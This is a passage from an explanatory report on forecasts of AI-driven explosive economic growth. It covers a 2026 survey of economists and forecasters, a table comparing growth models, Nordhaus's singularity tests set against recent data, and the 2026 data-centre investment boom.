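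Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI becomes able to do nearly all work. They rate no single objection as likely to succeed, but the small chances add up. If each of the five "unlikely" objections had an independent 15 percent chance of preventing explosive growth, at least one would succeed 56 percent of the time. The objections overlap, which lowers this figure. For example, if AI is good at solving problems in general, it will probably find ways around several bottlenecks at once.

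Another reason bottlenecks might not last is that doing a task produces data that can train AI to do it. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* describes a model of this process by Farboodi, Koh and Xia. In the model, when tasks are complements, people concentrate on the bottleneck tasks and so produce the data that eventually automates those tasks. Workers' wages hold up at first and later stagnate. Windfall Trust notes that growth in this model is unlimited only if data can remove all of AI's errors, which may not be possible.

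### What economists expect

Few economists expect anything close to explosive growth. From October 2025 to February 2026, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 people from AI companies and policy organisations, 38 forecasters with excellent track records, and several hundred members of the public for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026).

The economists predicted what would happen under several levels of AI ability in 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory as cheaply and reliably as people do today. The economists gave this scenario a 14 percent chance. The table shows their median forecasts of yearly US growth for 2045 to 2049.

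| Group | Overall forecast | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Top forecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The economists who took part were younger and more often European than the full group invited, but correcting for age-related experience and region barely changed the results. They were less certain about growth under rapid AI progress than the median forecast suggests. When Karger and colleagues combined the individual forecasts, the result was a 10 percent chance of growth above 8.4 percent a year in that scenario.

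Karger and colleagues found that long-run growth forecasts differ mostly because forecasters disagree about what highly capable AI would do to the economy. Cunningham had argued in 2025 that people disagree about growth mainly because they disagree about how capable AI will become.

Their reasons for expecting modest growth included slow adoption, ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. Slow adoption could lower growth considerably. The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, yet only half of factories and homes had electricity in the 1920s, according to Inc. Russia's summary of Acemoglu's argument. Spread over 40 years, the earlier 25-fold gain from making 80 percent of tasks free would mean growth of about 8 percent a year, and the 5-fold gain without job changes would mean about 4 percent. Besides slow adoption, a forecast near 3.5 percent therefore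 requires that people keep a large part of the work or that the remaining tasks hold back output more than in this example.

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, likewise distinguish AI's abilities from its effect on growth. They believe that AI's abilities are already rising rapidly, but consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They think 4 to 5 percent is a more reasonable baseline. They note that even Anthropic's economic model produces double-digit growth only in its most extreme scenario, in which US GDP is 32 percent higher by 2030, according to *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*.

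In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan made a related case in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think that how fast people and organisations change will determine how fast its effects arrive. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on work that is easy to check and on open-ended work.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel moved in the other direction that month, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier in the year, Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because of its rapid progress in mathematics. That progress is a strong reason to expect more capable AI but weaker evidence about growth, because a computer can check a proof and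 using the proof doesn't require building a factory.

The next table lists the forecasts alongside their assumptions. It includes Binder's estimate from input-output data and the slower scenario from Jones and Tonetti's model of weak links.

| Forecast | Work that AI takes over | Can capital multiply without workers? | Does research speed up? | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 5% within ten years | No | No | 0.1 to 0.15 points a year more than without AI |
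| Jones and Tonetti, slower scenario | A gradually rising share | Only if machines take over every task | Yes | 2.5% a year in 2075 |
| Economists surveyed, rapid scenario | AI can do most tasks, but firms may adopt it slowly | Left to each economist | Left to each economist | 3.5% a year in the late 2040s |
| GATE, default version | All tasks in time | Yes, once AI can do every task | Only for chips and AI software | Above 30% a year at 50–70% automation |
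| Binder | All | Yes | No | 38% a year, in physical output |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Nearly all | Nearly | Yes, but growth can be explosive without it | Even odds of 30% or more in some year this century |

Acemoglu and Binder could both be right, since Acemoglu describes the next ten years and Binder describes an economy that has already automated everything. The economists' answers for the rapid-progress scenario are harder to reconcile with the high forecasts, because AI in that scenario already has most of the abilities that the growth models assume.

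### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus asked which trends should appear if growth were about to accelerate sharply, and looked for early signs of them in the data. The blog post *Failed Singularity Model* describes the simulation behind these tests. In the simulation, the number of workers stays constant, capital becomes 10 percent more effective each year, and the elasticity of substitution between labour and information capital, such as computers, is 1.25.

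Growth accelerates in this model even though the rate of innovation never changes. If capital grows as fast as output and receives a share *s* of income, then

growth rate = 10% × *s* / (1 − *s*)

At a capital share of 20 percent, the economy grows by 2.5 percent a year. Because the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is above 1, the share rises. It reaches a third after about 26 years, when growth is 5 percent, and half about 20 years later, when growth is 10 percent. A rising capital share should therefore be one of the first signs of faster growth.

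Four of Nordhaus's six tests gave evidence against an approaching singularity, and he concluded that a singularity was unlikely before 2100. The table compares the main results, as Gulf News described them in *Robot-driven super productivity still a fantasy*, with more recent data.

| What should happen | What Nordhaus found | More recent data |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | It did not | About 1% a year in the US over the five years to 2025 |
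| Investment goods become cheaper relative to wages at an accelerating rate | They did not | US equipment prices fell by a little over 1% a year relative to consumer prices from 2017 to 2024, and industrial equipment did not become cheaper |
| Capital grows quickly relative to output | It did not | US investment in computing infrastructure has doubled as a share of GDP, but is still small |
| Capital's share of income rises | It did, modestly | Labour's share has fallen by about 6 percentage points worldwide since 1980 |

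The productivity figure comes from the data that Karger and colleagues showed their forecasters, and it covers too few years of widespread AI use to show much about AI's effect. The price data also do not exactly match Nordhaus's test, because he compared prices with wages.

Recent figures still show no clear sign of an approaching acceleration. Only the test based on capital's share of income points towards one, and it is the hardest to interpret because higher profit margins and property values can also raise that share. But the tests could miss a sudden change, since Jones and Tonetti's explosive and non-explosive paths look alike for decades. If machine prices rise early on, as Binder expects, that would even count as evidence against a singularity in Nordhaus's test.

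### The investment boom of 2026

Spending on data centres is the strongest recent sign that some investors expect much faster growth. Data centres, their hardware and their networks accounted for 1.4 percent of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7 percent before the boom, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. Windfall Trust reports that the five largest data-centre operators invested about $380 billion in 2025. Jessica and Jonathan Wachter estimate that this will rise to $755 billion in 2026 and $1.09 trillion in 2027, or about 19 percent of US private investment in buildings, equipment and software.

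The Wachters estimate that the AI sector's productivity would have to rise by about 170 percent to justify this spending, assuming that companies keep building until one more data centre would earn no extra profit. In their moderate scenario, the sector grows from 3 to 8 percent of the economy and adds about 5 percent to GDP by 2030, more than three times the gain Acemoglu forecasts, in less than half the time. Their highest estimate, 58 percent, requires two further jumps in productivity, in 2029 and 2030, each with a 50 percent chance of happening.

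This method shows what companies must believe, and those beliefs can be wrong. Each company may overbuild because it fears losing the whole market to a rival. Windfall Trust points out that the implied productivity gain would then be too high.

GATE predicts that investment rises long before output does, but investment would also rise first in an ordinary boom, in which companies expect high profits, build too much and then cut back. The size of the spending is not enough to distinguish the two. It is huge for a single industry but tiny compared with the quarter of world output that GATE's planner would invest. It also adds little to the total capital stock, since an extra 0.7 percent of GDP a year for five years comes to 3.5 percent of GDP, while the US capital stock is worth more than twice yearly GDP.

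Data centres also do not build other data centres, so the boom will become the kind of growth Albus or Binder had in mind only if the industries that make chips, turbines, transformers and machine tools expand rapidly while employing fewer people per unit of output. If those industries expand mainly by hiring, growth will slow when they run out of workers, even if every data centre is profitable.
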